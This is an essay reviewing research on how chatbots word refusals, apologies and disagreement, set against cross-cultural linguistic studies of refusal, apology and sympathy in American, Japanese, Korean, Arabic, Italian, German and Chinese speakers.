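Researchers have directly tested AI apologies only after errors. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made an error, a user called Alice complained, and the chatbot apologised and corrected it. The chatbot had given the wrong time for a booking, invented a research citation, or suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem-solving and teamwork.

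Participants chose between pairs of apologies. The rote version was just "I'm sorry." The explanatory version added how the mistake happened. The empathic version began "I'm so sorry" and described how the mistake might have affected the user, such as by wasting their time. The same correction followed each apology.

Across 1,326 choices, people preferred explanatory apologies to empathic ones, and empathic ones to rote ones. This order was clear for the booking, but people had no reliable preference for the invented citation. For the biased career advice, they preferred the empathic apology, which acknowledged that biased recommendations can unfairly limit people's choices. The explanatory apology attributed the bias to stereotypes in the training data, which some participants took as an excuse.

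Preferences depended on the person as well as the mistake. Participants who enjoyed small talk with chatbots were more likely to choose the empathic apology, and those who didn't were more likely to choose the rote one. People usually chose the rote version because it was brief. Those who rejected the empathic version mostly complained that it included unnecessary information, and few called it patronising or fake.

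Every version contained the word "sorry", so the experiment can't show whether apologising is better than silently correcting the error. Its results also apply only partly to refusals. Ashktorab and colleagues start from the philosopher Nick Smith's list of what a full apology involves. The person apologising accepts blame for a wrong, no longer stands by the decision that caused it, and promises not to do it again. An assistant that declines to fake a medical certificate has done nothing wrong, stands by its decision, and will decline the same request again. Its "sorry" is closer to an expression of sympathy, like the one people offer someone who has missed a train. Alice also always got what she needed straight after the apology, while a refused user doesn't.

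The preference for explanations probably carries over best from mistakes to refusals, since a reason is informative in both cases. But explaining a refusal often means finding fault with the user, rather than admitting the assistant's own fault. The preference for empathy after bias could apply when the refusal is a mistake. If an assistant treats a question about archery as a request for help with a weapon and later realises its error, it has insulted the user and has something to apologise for.

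### Polite pushback

When an assistant disagrees with a user's plans, the risk is reactance, the irritation and resistance that arise when people feel their freedom is being restricted. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, measured it in 158 people in the United States. Participants imagined that they had resolved to do something sensible, such as eat less salt after a diagnosis of high blood pressure, and were now about to do the opposite. They told a chatbot, and it tried to correct them in one of three styles:

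- **Direct.** The chatbot told the user what not to do and what to do instead.
- **Polite.** It made a suggestion, sometimes after saying that it respected the user's choice.
- **Verbal leakage.** It let its disapproval slip out, as if by accident, and then corrected itself: "Oh, you're going for something that might not... uh, support a balanced lifestyle."

The ratings below are on scales from 1 to 7. The last column gives the share of written comments in which people said they would change their plan.

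| Style | Anger | Threat to freedom | Persuasiveness | Surprise | Would change plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 11% |
| Polite | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Verbal leakage | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 22% |

The polite style provoked less anger, felt less threatening to people's freedom and was more persuasive than the direct one. The differences were 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists count as medium to large effects. Anger was low in every group, but there was clearly some reactance. One participant said the direct chatbot "Made me want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm", despite knowing it was right.

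Many participants called the polite chatbot bland, generic or automated, and one thought its reply was "already printed up". A few found it patronising. The chatbot was composing each reply for the plan the user had just described, so wording can seem scripted even when it isn't. Cox and colleagues conclude that politeness lowers reactance but is less engaging. The claim about engagement is less secure, because it rests on these comments and the low surprise ratings. Participants rated the three styles about the same on whether the message had caught their attention and made them stop and think.

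The chatbots in the experiment also differed in more than tone. The direct one gave orders ("You should not eat a burger, fries, and coke"), while the polite one left the decision to the user. Brown and Levinson would call the polite style negative politeness, and it expressed no sympathy or claim to understand. A blunt correction that made no demands, such as "Some employers do call the clinic", might provoke less reactance than the direct style did.

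### Warmth for some users

In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked 22 creative writers how they felt about refusals in several tones. Each writer brought three requests from work in progress, such as help with a plot outline, and a chatbot refused them all. The standard version began "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that". Other versions were humorous, romantic, inspirational or openly critical. Every refusal gave reasons and suggested activities that did not involve AI, such as visiting a café for ideas about a setting.

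Most of the writers wanted both reasons and alternatives. They disagreed about warmth, depending on how they saw the chatbot. Those who saw it as a tool wanted neutral wording, without what one called "a lot of useless things". Others wanted a collaborator and read encouragement and questions as signs that the chatbot cared about them. A few liked being provoked, because criticism made them want to prove the chatbot wrong. Some said they wouldn't consider a refusal's content if its tone was wrong for them.

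This is early evidence that people want different wording depending on whether they see an assistant as a servant, an expert or something else. The politeness formula would call for deference from a servant, but the writers who saw the chatbot as a tool mostly wanted plain wording, which fits the calculator metaphor better. Preferences also shifted within a single project, as some writers wanted encouragement while their ideas were unclear and a challenge later on. Qin and colleagues studied 22 people who knew in advance that the chatbot would refuse them, so they can show that such differences exist but not how common they are.

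### Help, reasons and sympathy

The familiar advice to refuse "nicely" combines sympathy, an explanation, and whatever help the assistant can still give. The evidence is strongest for offering that help, which had the largest effect in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. The creative writers and the participants in the study by Wester and colleagues also liked being pointed to something else. The main doubt is how much of the effect would remain if the assistant admitted to holding something back.

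Explanations have smaller benefits, but the evidence for them is cleaner because Nahar and colleagues added a reason and changed nothing else. The benefit was clear only when refusals were rare. A reason can also backfire if it sounds like an excuse or a reprimand.

Sympathy has the least support, mainly because none of these studies tested it alone in a refusal. The empathic apologies came closest, but they followed errors and went beyond stock phrases by describing the harm done. A phrase like "I understand how stressful this must be" could improve a refusal, worsen it or make no difference. Even if it helps, nothing in the studies suggests it could replace an explanation or practical help.

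Most of the measured effects come from the United States. Zheng, Nahar, Cox and their colleagues recruited only there, as did *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a survey and interview study of refusals in mental health support. Ashktorab and colleagues don't say where their participants lived, and Pasch doesn't say where the Arena's voters lived. Qin and colleagues work in Guangzhou and Hong Kong but don't give their writers' countries. None of these studies compares countries, and Zheng and colleagues warn that people elsewhere may see refusals differently.

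## How do people refuse and disagree in different cultures?

Linguists have compared refusals across countries since the 1980s, often to help language learners avoid giving offence. In every country they have studied, people soften a "no" in much the same few ways, especially by expressing regret and giving a reason. Countries differ more in which of these comes first, how detailed the reason is, and how much the wording depends on the other person's rank.

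### "I'm sorry" first, or "I'd love to" first

In a questionnaire, Takahashi and Beebe asked Americans and Japanese how they would turn down a friend's dinner invitation. Americans typically began with a positive opinion, followed by regret, an excuse and thanks. An American might write, "I'd love to. I'm sorry, but I have tickets that night. Thanks for asking." The Japanese typically began with an apology and went straight to the excuse. When the invitation was to a boss's party, Americans again tended to say something pleasant before expressing regret. Takahashi and Beebe remark that a refusal opening with regret sounds a little abrupt to Americans.

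The figures below show how often the average person used each formula over the questionnaire's twelve situations.

| Formula | Japanese | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal ("no", "I can't") | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Regret or apology | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Alternative | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Attempt to dissuade | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Avoidance | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| Positive opinion | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Thanks | 1.8 | 3.0 |

The Japanese were half as direct as the Americans and almost three times as evasive, which fits the stereotype. But another 40 Japanese who answered the same questionnaire in English averaged about 1.0 for avoidance, less than the Americans. Either the evasiveness has more to do with speaking Japanese than with being Japanese, or these learners didn't know how to be evasive in English.

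A high score in the dissuasion row can mean extra kindness, because Takahashi and Beebe's category includes telling the other person not to worry as well as threats, guilt trips and criticism. In one situation, a cleaner offers to pay for a vase she has broken. Americans typically told her not to worry and gave a brief explanation. The Japanese told her not to worry, added a maxim such as "Things with shapes eventually break", and then told her again.

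Rank also affected refusals in a 1990 study by Beebe, Takahashi and Uliss-Weltz. Japanese participants expressed regret more often to people above them than to people below them. American participants paid more attention to familiarity, keeping refusals brief with both superiors and subordinates and giving friends and acquaintances more detail. The study also found that Japanese excuses were vaguer than American ones, a contrast later writers have often repeated.

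### A bigger sample, and fewer differences

*Indirectness in Request Refusals* (Yasui, 2005), a master's thesis at Michigan State University, tested some of these claims on 125 Americans and 94 Japanese. Each person read one scenario in which a boss or co-worker asked for help with a computer problem, then wrote a reply in their own language.

The 125 Americans and 94 Japanese both relied mainly on excuses and alternatives. The Americans gave 113 excuses and 69 alternatives, and the Japanese gave 102 and 61. Both groups most often ended with an alternative, but 51 of the Americans opened with an excuse, while 51 of the Japanese opened with an apology. The Japanese apologised 70 times in all and the Americans 22 times.

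One Japanese respondent used five formulas in a single refusal:

| Japanese | In English | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| *moshiwake nai kedo* | "I'm sorry, but" | Apology |
| *hontoni tasukete agetai kedomo* | "I really want to help you, but" | Wish |
| *ima isogashi node* | "I'm busy at the moment, so" | Excuse |
| *dekinai desu* | "I can't" | Negative ability |
| *sumimasen* | "I'm sorry" | Apology |

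Eleven Japanese people apologised at both the start and the end like this, and only one American did. The middle of the refusal is fairly familiar, though, with a wish, an excuse and a plain "I can't".

Yasui's results did not support several stereotypes. On a scale from 1 (general excuses, such as "I'm busy") to 3 (specific ones), the two groups scored about the same, with 2.05 for the Americans and 2.17 for the Japanese. Six Americans but only three Japanese used the refusal that starts with a reluctant "yes", which scholars have described as characteristically Japanese. The Japanese also apologised more to the co-worker (41 times in 49 replies) than to the boss (29 times in 45), the reverse of what the 1990 study would predict.

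Americans and Japanese people fit the stereotypes better in how they described themselves than in how they refused. Americans said they liked direct communication more than the Japanese did (4.6 vs. 4.0 on a seven-point scale) and indirect communication less (3.2 vs. 3.9). But the Japanese rated the two styles about equally.

Yasui's results are also limited because she didn't require anyone to refuse, and the Americans more often meant to help, at least partly. Some of the gap in apologies may exist because people who agree to a request have less to apologise for. The request also involved a computer problem, for which "I'm not good with computers" is an easy excuse. This may have made the two groups' excuses more similar than they would be for a dinner invitation.

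### Korean and Arabic speakers

For *Expressing refusals in Korean and in American English*, Kwon (2004) gave the questionnaire from the 1990 study to 40 Koreans and 37 Americans. The Koreans hesitated more and refused directly far less often. They often apologised before refusing, while the Americans often began with praise or thanks. The Koreans also softened their refusals more for superiors, but the Americans' refusals changed little with rank.

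The two groups also gave different kinds of reasons. A Korean might turn down a boss's invitation because of a father's sixtieth birthday, a reason no American gave. The sixtieth birthday is traditionally a major family celebration in Korea, so it is a much stronger excuse there. How persuasive a reason is depends partly on what the hearer knows, because an American reader unaware of this tradition could take the birthday for an ordinary scheduling conflict.

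Koreans carry some of these habits into English. *Pragmatic transfer and proficiency in refusals of Korean EFL learners*, a Boston University thesis, compared 111 learners at three levels. Beginners refused briefly and abruptly, while advanced learners refused in the most Korean way. Takahashi and Beebe had argued the same about Japanese learners in the United States. Some of those learners were fluent enough to write that they felt "honored" by an invitation to a party. So a user who writes to an assistant in excellent English may still have Korean or Japanese ideas of a proper refusal.

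*Refusals Realizations in Three Different Cultures* (Al-Kahtani, 2005) compared ten Americans, ten Arabs and ten Japanese, all writing in English. The groups refused requests in nearly identical ways. When a boss asked them to stay late or a classmate asked to borrow notes, they typically expressed regret and then gave an excuse. When an employee asked for more pay, they typically said something agreeable and then put the matter off. The groups differed more when refusing invitations and suggestions. When a salesman invited them to an expensive restaurant, one American said he or she had decided to sign with another company, an Arab respondent cited other appointments, and a Japanese respondent had "something important to think about".

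When AI assistants refuse something, it is usually a request, so this similarity is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the same refusal everywhere. The old stock reply "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request" begins with regret, as people in all three groups typically did, but omits the excuse that nearly all of them would have given.

The study is too small to support much more than that. Al-Kahtani called a sequence typical of the Japanese when four out of ten used it. His ten Arab participants came from Saudi Arabia, Syria, Jordan, Egypt and Morocco, and seven of them were doctoral students. Writing in English may also have made the groups' responses more similar.

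*The Pragmatics of Refusing a Request in Italian and American English* (Verzella and Tommaso, 2020) reviews another study of Arabic, a set of role-plays by Morkus in which Egyptians invoked the name of God or quoted a proverb while refusing, and the Americans never did either. A count of apologies and excuses would miss these fixed phrases. They are as reusable as "I understand how frustrating this must be", but their users regard them as good manners.

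Verzella and Tommaso also describe a study by Liao and Bresnahan, in which Chinese speakers refused briefly and seldom said "I'd like to". Liao and Bresnahan attributed this to the speakers' fear that they would have to comply once they had said something positive. Such a listener might take the American opening "I'd love to, but" as an invitation to persuade the person refusing.

### Differences within the West

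The common contrast between a direct West and an indirect East looks too simple in light of Verzella and Tommaso's study. In 2016, student helpers approached other students on campus, 50 in North Dakota and 50 in southern Italy. They chatted about international friends, then asked each student to join a conversation group for foreign students that would meet three times a week for two hours. The researchers designed the request so that people would say no.

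Nobody refused bluntly. The figures below give the percentage of refusals in which Verzella and Tommaso treated each feature as prominent.

| Feature | Americans | Italians |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for the idea | 60 | 26 |
| Explanation | 48 | 70 |
| Apology | 16 | 30 |
| Direct "no" or "I can't" | 38 | 28 |
| Avoidance ("I'll think about it") | 38 | 46 |

A typical American answer was "I can't. But this is a great idea". A typical Italian one was *Non posso proprio; ho gli esami. Devo studiare* ("I really can't; I have exams. I have to study"). Italians also shared more about themselves. One woman told the stranger she would graduate in about twenty days and had no idea what she would do afterwards.

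In Brown and Levinson's terms, the Americans leaned towards positive politeness and the Italians towards negative politeness. Verzella and Tommaso also suggest that the Americans were protecting the other person's face while the Italians were protecting their own. That may be right, but they didn't ask the students about their intentions. They also counted "I'll think about it" as a refusal, though a few of the students may really have intended to think about it.

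Their review lists more contrasts that don't follow a division between East and West. Germans use more phrases of appreciation than Spaniards, who are more indirect. In a comparison of 50 Persian-language and 50 English-language films, the English speakers apologised more when refusing. Mexicans and Dominicans share a language, but the Mexicans used a wider range of strategies and took more turns to refuse.

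### What people write and what they say

Most of this evidence comes from written discourse completion tests. Verzella and Tommaso object that refusing on paper is easy, because people have plenty of time and nobody in front of them to offend. Takahashi and Beebe acknowledged this problem; their only natural speech data came from native English speakers.

The tests can also force a refusal that would never happen in real life. Al-Kahtani's version printed the boss's reply below the blank, "That's too bad. I was hoping you could stay." Respondents therefore had to write a refusal, though many of them might have stayed late in a real office.

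Written answers do have one advantage here, because an assistant's refusals are usually written too. A person composing a careful reply to an imaginary boss is in some ways more like a chatbot than like someone stopped on the way to a lecture. But a written test leaves out the back-and-forth, including what happens when the other person asks again.

The studies also drew their participants from narrow groups. Nearly all of Yasui's American respondents studied communication, and most of her Japanese respondents studied literature or linguistics at one national university. Verzella and Tommaso recruited only students, from two regions, and the Americans may not be representative of New York, nor the Italians of Milan. Researchers then label the results "American" or "Japanese", although nationality is only one influence on how a person talks.

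These tests measure how people refuse, not how they react to being refused, which is the most serious gap for judging AI refusals. Martínez-Flor and Usó-Juan (2011) treat the two as separate in their review of research tools for refusals, with one set of instruments for what people produce and another for what they notice and judge. A Japanese user who would open a refusal with an apology might still be happy with an assistant that doesn't.

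### How a refusal sounds from the other side

Ebsworth and Kodama (2011), in *The pragmatics of refusals in English and Japanese*, asked about reactions. Eight pairs of American women and eight of Japanese women acted out a request and its refusal, each pair in its own language. The researchers then interviewed the women and checked their interpretations with bilingual experts.

In both English and Japanese, a successful refusal took several turns, with many fillers and hedges. Americans often proposed another plan and spoke of the importance of honesty. Japanese participants often implied the refusal by postponing, and left more sentences unfinished. They found some of the American refusals impolite, while Americans thought the Japanese habit of postponing was a problem.

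The two complaints would require opposite behavior from an assistant. One user might find "Let me think about whether I can help with that" considerate and "I can't help with that, but here's another idea" rude, while another might find the first evasive and the second honest. With 32 women in total, the study can show that such clashes happen but not how often. The finding about alternatives also conflicts with Takahashi and Beebe's finding that Japanese respondents offered more alternatives than Americans did.

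People can misjudge each other's tone even when they share a language. In *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025) asked 23 people in Britain and 26 in the United States to mark on a scale how strongly a speaker felt when making remarks such as "You've been very helpful." Each remark paired one of seven adjectives, including "helpful", "difficult" and "concerned", with "slightly", "kind of", "quite", "very" or "extremely".

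British participants took "very" as stronger than Americans did. They took "quite" as weaker, but only with negative adjectives. The two groups did not differ reliably on the other three words. So if an assistant pushes back with "I'm quite concerned about this plan", an American user may hear a firmer warning than a British user would.

The researchers also tested whether politeness explained the gap, since British listeners might share the American meaning of "quite" but assume that a polite speaker is understating. In a second experiment, with 39 people, a narrator described each situation, so nobody in the story had a reason to be polite. The difference over "very" disappeared but the difference over "quite" remained, which suggests that the literal meaning of "quite" probably does vary between the countries.

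Machino and colleagues then built a model in which a listener works out what a speaker meant by assuming that the speaker balances three aims:

$$U(w \mid s) = \phi_i\,U_i(w \mid s) + \phi_s\,U_s(w) - C(w)$$

*w* is the wording and *s* is what the speaker really thinks, for example how helpful the advice was. *U<sub>i</sub>* measures how well the wording conveys that, *U<sub>s</sub>* how kind it sounds, and *C* the effort of adding a word such as "very". The weights *φ<sub>i</sub>* and *φ<sub>s</sub>* set how much the speaker cares about being informative and being kind. A listener who hears an extra word assumes the speaker had a reason to make the effort.

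The researchers fitted versions of the model in which different parts could vary between Britain and the United States. The version that let everything vary was best by one standard measure of fit, while the version that let only the meaning of "quite" vary was best by another, which penalises complexity more heavily. Removing kindness from the model made almost no difference. Machino and colleagues suspect that their politeness ratings, from a third experiment with 40 people, measured kindness poorly, or that giving each country a single norm averaged out real differences within it.

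The effects for individual words were modest, the samples were small, and none of the remarks was a refusal. Still, the result suggests that some misunderstandings arise because two people use a word differently, not because their manners differ.

### Is face universal?

English-speaking researchers developed both the categories used in these counts and the theory used to interpret them. Brown and Levinson meant their theory of face to hold in all cultures. But according to Haugh (2005), most researchers who have tested its concept of negative face, the desire for freedom from interference, against languages other than English have called it biased towards Anglo-American ideas of politeness.

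Matsumoto (1988) based her argument in *Reexamination of the universality of face* on Japanese. According to *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language* (Pizziconi, 2003), she argued that Japanese people see themselves mainly as members of groups, and care less about guarding a private territory than about acting in a way that suits their place among others.

One of her examples is the remark that today is Saturday. *Kyoo* means "today", *wa* marks it as the topic, and *doyoobi* means "Saturday". The speaker then has to choose a form of "is":

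- *Kyoo wa doyoobi **da***, to a friend.
- *Kyoo wa doyoobi **desu***, to someone who calls for ordinary politeness.
- *Kyoo wa doyoobi **degozaimasu***, to someone who calls for great deference.

Saying what day it is doesn't threaten anyone's face, but Japanese grammar still requires the speaker to indicate their relationship to the listener. Matsumoto's other example is the greeting *doozo yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, which literally asks the listener to treat the speaker well. Brown and Levinson's theory would count this imposition as a threat to the listener's face, but in Japanese it is polite because it acknowledges the relationship.

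In 1989, Sachiko Ide drew a broader distinction between politeness as volition, the strategic choice of wording that Brown and Levinson described, and politeness as discernment (*wakimae* in Japanese), which means following the forms a situation requires, as one follows etiquette. She and her colleagues thought every language has both, but that discernment dominates in Japanese and volition in American English. In *Roots of the wakimae aspect of linguistic politeness* (2012), Ide traced the Japanese pattern to the language's many forms for marking a speaker's attitude and to a sense of self that separates insiders from outsiders.

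In 1990, the linguist Yueguo Gu used Chinese to challenge Brown and Levinson's account of politeness. He argued that Chinese society enforces politeness as a norm, which includes speaking modestly of oneself and respectfully of others, so rudeness is a moral failure and not just a poor strategy. He also pointed out that offers and invitations, which Brown and Levinson class as threats to the hearer's freedom, don't normally count as threats in Chinese.

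Pizziconi agrees with critics that Brown and Levinson neglected polite forms that speakers use when no face is at risk, and that they said too little about how cultures rank different impositions. But she thinks the critics overstate their case, because Japanese speakers do protect one another's territory. She cites the linguist Akio Kamio, who contrasted two ways of telling someone they are getting carried away. *Kimi wa hashagi sugi da* ("You're overexcited") is a flat statement, while *Kimi, hashagi sugi ja nai no* ("Aren't you a bit overexcited?") is a question that leaves the judgement to the person it concerns. It is gentler, just as "I don't think that's a good plan" is gentler than "That's a bad plan" in English.

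She thinks politeness works in much the same way everywhere, but cultures differ over what counts as losing face and how openly people must attend to it. Pizziconi concludes that even in Japanese, politeness shows more clearly in how people use their options than in the honorific forms themselves.

Yasui's refusal data partly support each side. All 45 Japanese who answered the boss used honorifics, compared with 6 of the 49 who answered the co-worker. This is discernment, and it is close to a rule. But the same people chose freely among apologies, excuses and alternatives, and those choices were fairly similar to the Americans'.

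The Japanese evidence means that an assistant has to choose a level of politeness before deciding whether to express sympathy. An English reply can leave the relationship between assistant and user vague, but Japanese sentences have to end in *da*, *desu* or something more formal. A sympathetic phrase with the wrong ending could offend the user before they reach the refusal.

### Disagreement

Researchers have compared refusals more systematically than pushback, but refusing a suggestion usually involves disagreeing with it. When a friend in Al-Kahtani's questionnaire recommended a new diet, the Americans typically said they didn't want to try it, the Arabs said "no" and gave a reason, and the Japanese only gave a reason. When a student told a teacher that the class needed more conversation, the Americans typically thanked the student before stating a principle, the Japanese agreed first,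 and the Arabs went straight to a reason. Each group had only ten people, so these results are only hints, but they do show that how bluntly a group refuses can vary with the situation.

In some communities, open argument is a sign of closeness. Deborah Schiffrin's *Jewish Argument as Sociability* (1984) describes Jewish speakers in Philadelphia who contradicted and competed with one another at length while staying affectionate. Arguing was part of enjoying each other's company, and a careful "I understand why you might think that" could have sounded cold to them.

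Schiffrin's speakers were Americans too, so a national average for directness would have been a poor guide to what they liked. They also knew one another well and could tell when an argument was friendly. An assistant that contradicts a stranger has no such history with them, so the same bluntness may come across as contempt.

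## Do apology and sympathy mean the same thing everywhere?

Listeners in different countries may interpret "I'm sorry" and "I understand how stressful this must be" differently, even though most languages have equivalents for both. An apology can mean that the speaker is at fault or only that they regret what happened. A sympathetic speaker can focus on someone's trouble or try to lift their mood.

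### What "I'm sorry" admits

Americans use an apology mainly to settle who is to blame, while Japanese people use it to express regret that something has gone wrong, according to *Cultural Differences in the Function and Meaning of Apologies* (Maddux, Kim and colleagues, 2011). The paper's explanation is that Americans tend to attribute events to individuals, while Japanese people more often attribute them to groups or circumstances. Someone who apologises in Japan is therefore not necessarily accepting personal blame.

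The researchers first surveyed 38 American and 40 Japanese students, all women. The averages below, except in the first row, are on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

| Question | Japanese | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Apologies made in the past week | 11.05 | 4.51 |
| Would apologise for something I did | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| Would apologise for something a co-worker did | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Apologising means admitting guilt | 4.05 | 4.82 |
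| Apologising helps show that the apologiser is a good person | 3.40 | 4.60 |

The first row is the least reliable, because the number of apologies varied so much from student to student that a few heavy apologisers could have produced the gap. The gap also narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance on a two-sided test. The answers about guilt are more informative. The Japanese average is almost exactly neutral, so these students were less inclined than the Americans to assume that an apology admits guilt, but they didn't deny it.

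In a second study, 102 American and 103 Japanese students played a manager who was hiring a tax accountant. They watched a video of a job interview in which the candidate was accused of filing a false tax return for a client. Half the students heard that she hadn't known the rules, and the other half that she had done it on purpose. In every version she accepted responsibility, apologised and promised it would not happen again.

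| Rating of the candidate | Ignorance: Japanese | Ignorance: Americans | Intent: Japanese | Intent: Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in her integrity | 4.78 | 5.22 | 3.39 | 3.20 |
| Willingness to take a risk on her | 3.28 | 3.07 | 3.46 | 2.83 |
| Responsibility they would give her | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.61 | 3.07 |

After the deliberate offence, the Japanese were clearly more willing than the Americans to take a risk on her and give her responsibility. Maddux and colleagues argue that this is because Americans hear an apology for dishonesty as a confession, which outweighs the remorse. They also say in their abstract that apologies for incompetence worked somewhat better on Americans than on the Japanese, but the results don't support this. None of the differences after the innocent mistake was significant, and two of the three in the table were in the opposite direction.

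The experiment also had no candidate who stayed silent or denied wrongdoing, so it can't isolate the effect of the apology. Japanese students may simply be more forgiving of a dishonest accountant, whatever she says.

Translation also makes apologies hard to compare. The most common Japanese word for an apology, *sumimasen*, ended one of the refusals in Yasui's study, but it also expresses concern and can mean "excuse me". *The Implications of Apology* (1986), an article on law and culture in Japan and the United States, describes how such conventional phrases mix guilt and obligation with gratitude. Some of the gap between Japanese and American apologies may therefore arise because *sumimasen* covers more than apology.

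### Sorry for what?

When a user asks for a fake medical certificate, an assistant might reply, "I'm sorry, but I can't write that." The reply is just polite if apologising only acknowledges an inconvenience. But if apologising means taking the blame, the reply implies that the assistant owed the user the certificate, which gives the user a reason to argue.

English allows both readings, and the ambiguity can matter. Maddux and colleagues describe a military dispute in which the United States expressed regret over the death of a Chinese pilot. China took this as an apology, but the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, insisted there was "nothing to apologize for", because apologising would have meant accepting responsibility.

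This suggests that the near-disappearance of apologies from OpenAI's and Anthropic's refusals could matter more to Japanese users than to American ones. When nobody is at fault, an American may barely miss an apology, while a Japanese user may feel that the assistant has ignored the inconvenience. But this is a guess from studies of people who had, or might have, done something wrong. Americans also say "I'm sorry" to express sympathy without admitting fault, as they do at funerals.

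What accompanies the apology may also matter. Maddux and colleagues cite research by Fehr and Gelfand (2010), who found that people who see themselves as independent respond best to apologies that offer compensation, while people who define themselves through their relationships respond best to apologies that include empathy. In a refusal, the closest thing to compensation is an alternative, such as an honest message to the manager. The first group might prefer "I'm sorry" followed by an offer of help, and the second might prefer it followed by sympathy.

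Findings about Japan may not hold for the rest of East Asia. *Cross-cultural differences in apology* compared 376 people in the United States, China and Korea and found that the three groups differed in how strongly they wanted, intended and felt obliged to apologise. In all three countries, people felt more obliged to apologise to a stranger than to a friend. If users regard an assistant as a stranger, they may expect more apology from it than from someone they know.

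### Sympathy that dwells on the loss

Americans and Germans differ in how much their sympathy focuses on what has gone wrong. In *Focusing on the negative*, Koopmann-Holm and Tsai (2014) investigated this in four studies, with a total of 525 American and German students according to Medical Xpress (2015). They first compared sympathy cards sold in each country and found that the American cards contained more positive and less negative content. An American card might mention comforting memories, while a German one would mention the pain of the death.

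The proposed explanation is that Americans are keener to avoid negative feelings. This wish is separate from how bad people actually feel, and it better predicted how they expressed sympathy. To test whether it was also a cause, Koopmann-Holm and Tsai randomly assigned students to push negative images away or pull them closer. The students then picked a card for an acquaintance whose father had died. In both countries, those who had pushed the images away were less likely to choose a card with negative content. This experiment supports the explanation more convincingly than a survey could, because the researchers changed people's inclination to avoid negative feelings instead of only measuring it.

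*What constitutes a compassionate response?* (2021) examined how people receive sympathy cards, rather than which ones they choose to give, and predicted that Americans and Germans would each prefer their own country's style. According to the research review in *Compassion in Mexico and the United States* (Hernandez, Llerena and colleagues, 2025), Americans consider positive cards more compassionate than negative ones, and Germans consider the reverse to be true. This is rare evidence of how the same words come across in two countries.

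Hernandez and colleagues also asked people in Mexico and the United States to choose the images that most resembled a compassionate face, then combined each group's choices into composite faces. The Mexican composites looked sadder and less happy than the American ones, and Mexicans were more likely to say that compassion includes sharing the other person's emotions. Earlier work found that people in China also imagine a compassionate face mirroring distress, while people in Ecuador imagine it showing positive and negative feelings about equally. So the United States, often treated as the standard case, may be the unusual one among these four countries.

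"I understand how stressful this must be" acknowledges the person's stress without offering reassurance, which is closer to a German sympathy card than an American one. ChatGPT's "you're not broken" is more like the American pattern because it offers reassurance right away. A German user who said they were exhausted might find that reassurance dismissive, while an American might find a long acknowledgement of their exhaustion depressing.

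The comparison has limits, because a bereavement is much more serious than a refused request. The person sending the card also didn't cause the death, whereas an assistant that sympathises with a disappointed user has usually caused the disappointment.

### Comfort without naming the feeling

The stock phrase also names the user's feeling, which isn't equally welcome everywhere. In *Explaining Cultural Differences in Evaluations of Emotional Support Behaviors* (2003), Burleson and Mortenson had Chinese and American students rate comforting messages that differed in "person-centredness". Messages low on this measure tell the upset person that they shouldn't feel that way, while messages high on it acknowledge the feeling and help the person talk about it. Both groups considered the highly person-centred messages more sensitive, but the Chinese students were less critical of messages that ignored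 the feeling.

This difference is one of degree. It suggests that leaving out "I understand how you feel" may bother people less in China, not that Chinese people prefer coldness.

Kim, Sherman and Taylor (2008), in *Culture and Social Support*, distinguish explicit support, in which people tell others about a problem and get advice or comfort, from implicit support, which comes from being with or just thinking about people they are close to, without discussing the problem. In one experiment they review, Asian American and European American students faced a stressful task that included giving a speech. Beforehand, some wrote about a group they were close to, and others wrote a letter asking such people for support. The Asian Americans felt less stressed and had lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol when they had written about their group than when they had asked for support. The European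 Americans showed the opposite pattern.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to a worry about burdening other people, which asking for help makes worse. That worry may be weaker with a machine, because people don't expect a chatbot to get tired of their problems. But an assistant that tells a user how stressed they must be still brings up a feeling they may have chosen to keep private. Just drafting the message to the manager would be closer to implicit support, although an assistant can't provide the long-standing relationship that makes such support work between people.

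People can also express distress in ways that a stock phrase doesn't match. In *The Effectiveness of Somatization in Communicating Distress*, Koreans and Americans read accounts of bad experiences that described either emotions alone or emotions and bodily symptoms. Koreans felt more sympathy when the writer mentioned symptoms (3.56, compared with 3.09 for emotions alone), but for Americans it made no reliable difference (4.33 and 4.47). The effect was small, but it suggests that a Korean user who mentions headaches may be giving a good reason for sympathy, which an assistant that responds only to words such as "stressed" would miss.

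### Do language models have an English style of empathy?

Some researchers think chatbots have inherited one culture's way of showing sympathy. In *Who Cares?*, a paper for a 2026 workshop on empathy and design, Branch and Covaci write that most language models produce only "low context" empathy. They describe it as an English style that differs significantly from the "high context" empathy of Chinese discourse. The terms come from the anthropologist Edward T. Hall. In low-context communication, the words carry most of the meaning, while in high-context communication, much of it comes from the situation and the relationship.

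Branch and Covaci didn't test this claim. They interpreted three pairs of English replies from GPT-5.2, each with one warm and one neutral reply, without asking any users. Their only source for the claim is a 2023 workshop paper by R. Shao, *An empathetic AI for mental health intervention*. Its full title refers to defining and examining artificial empathy, but doesn't mention Chinese or context.

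A different project matches the claim much more closely. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a company's summary of research on "high-context empathy", describes ordinary models as direct and wordy, and Chinese empathy as indirect, concise and reliant on subtle cues. The researchers built a collection of Chinese dialogues and trained a model on it, which averaged 59.3 for empathy, compared with 46.6 for other models. This may be the source of the claim, though the similar wording doesn't prove it.

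Even so, the scores only weakly support the claim. They suggest that a model can learn a style from examples, but the project assumed, rather than showed, that this style is the Chinese one. One example also seems to contradict the description. The trained model told a user worried about an exam, "Don't worry! Put down your phone and start revising right away!" The reply is brief and practical, but its second sentence is a direct command, which Brown and Levinson would call bald on record.

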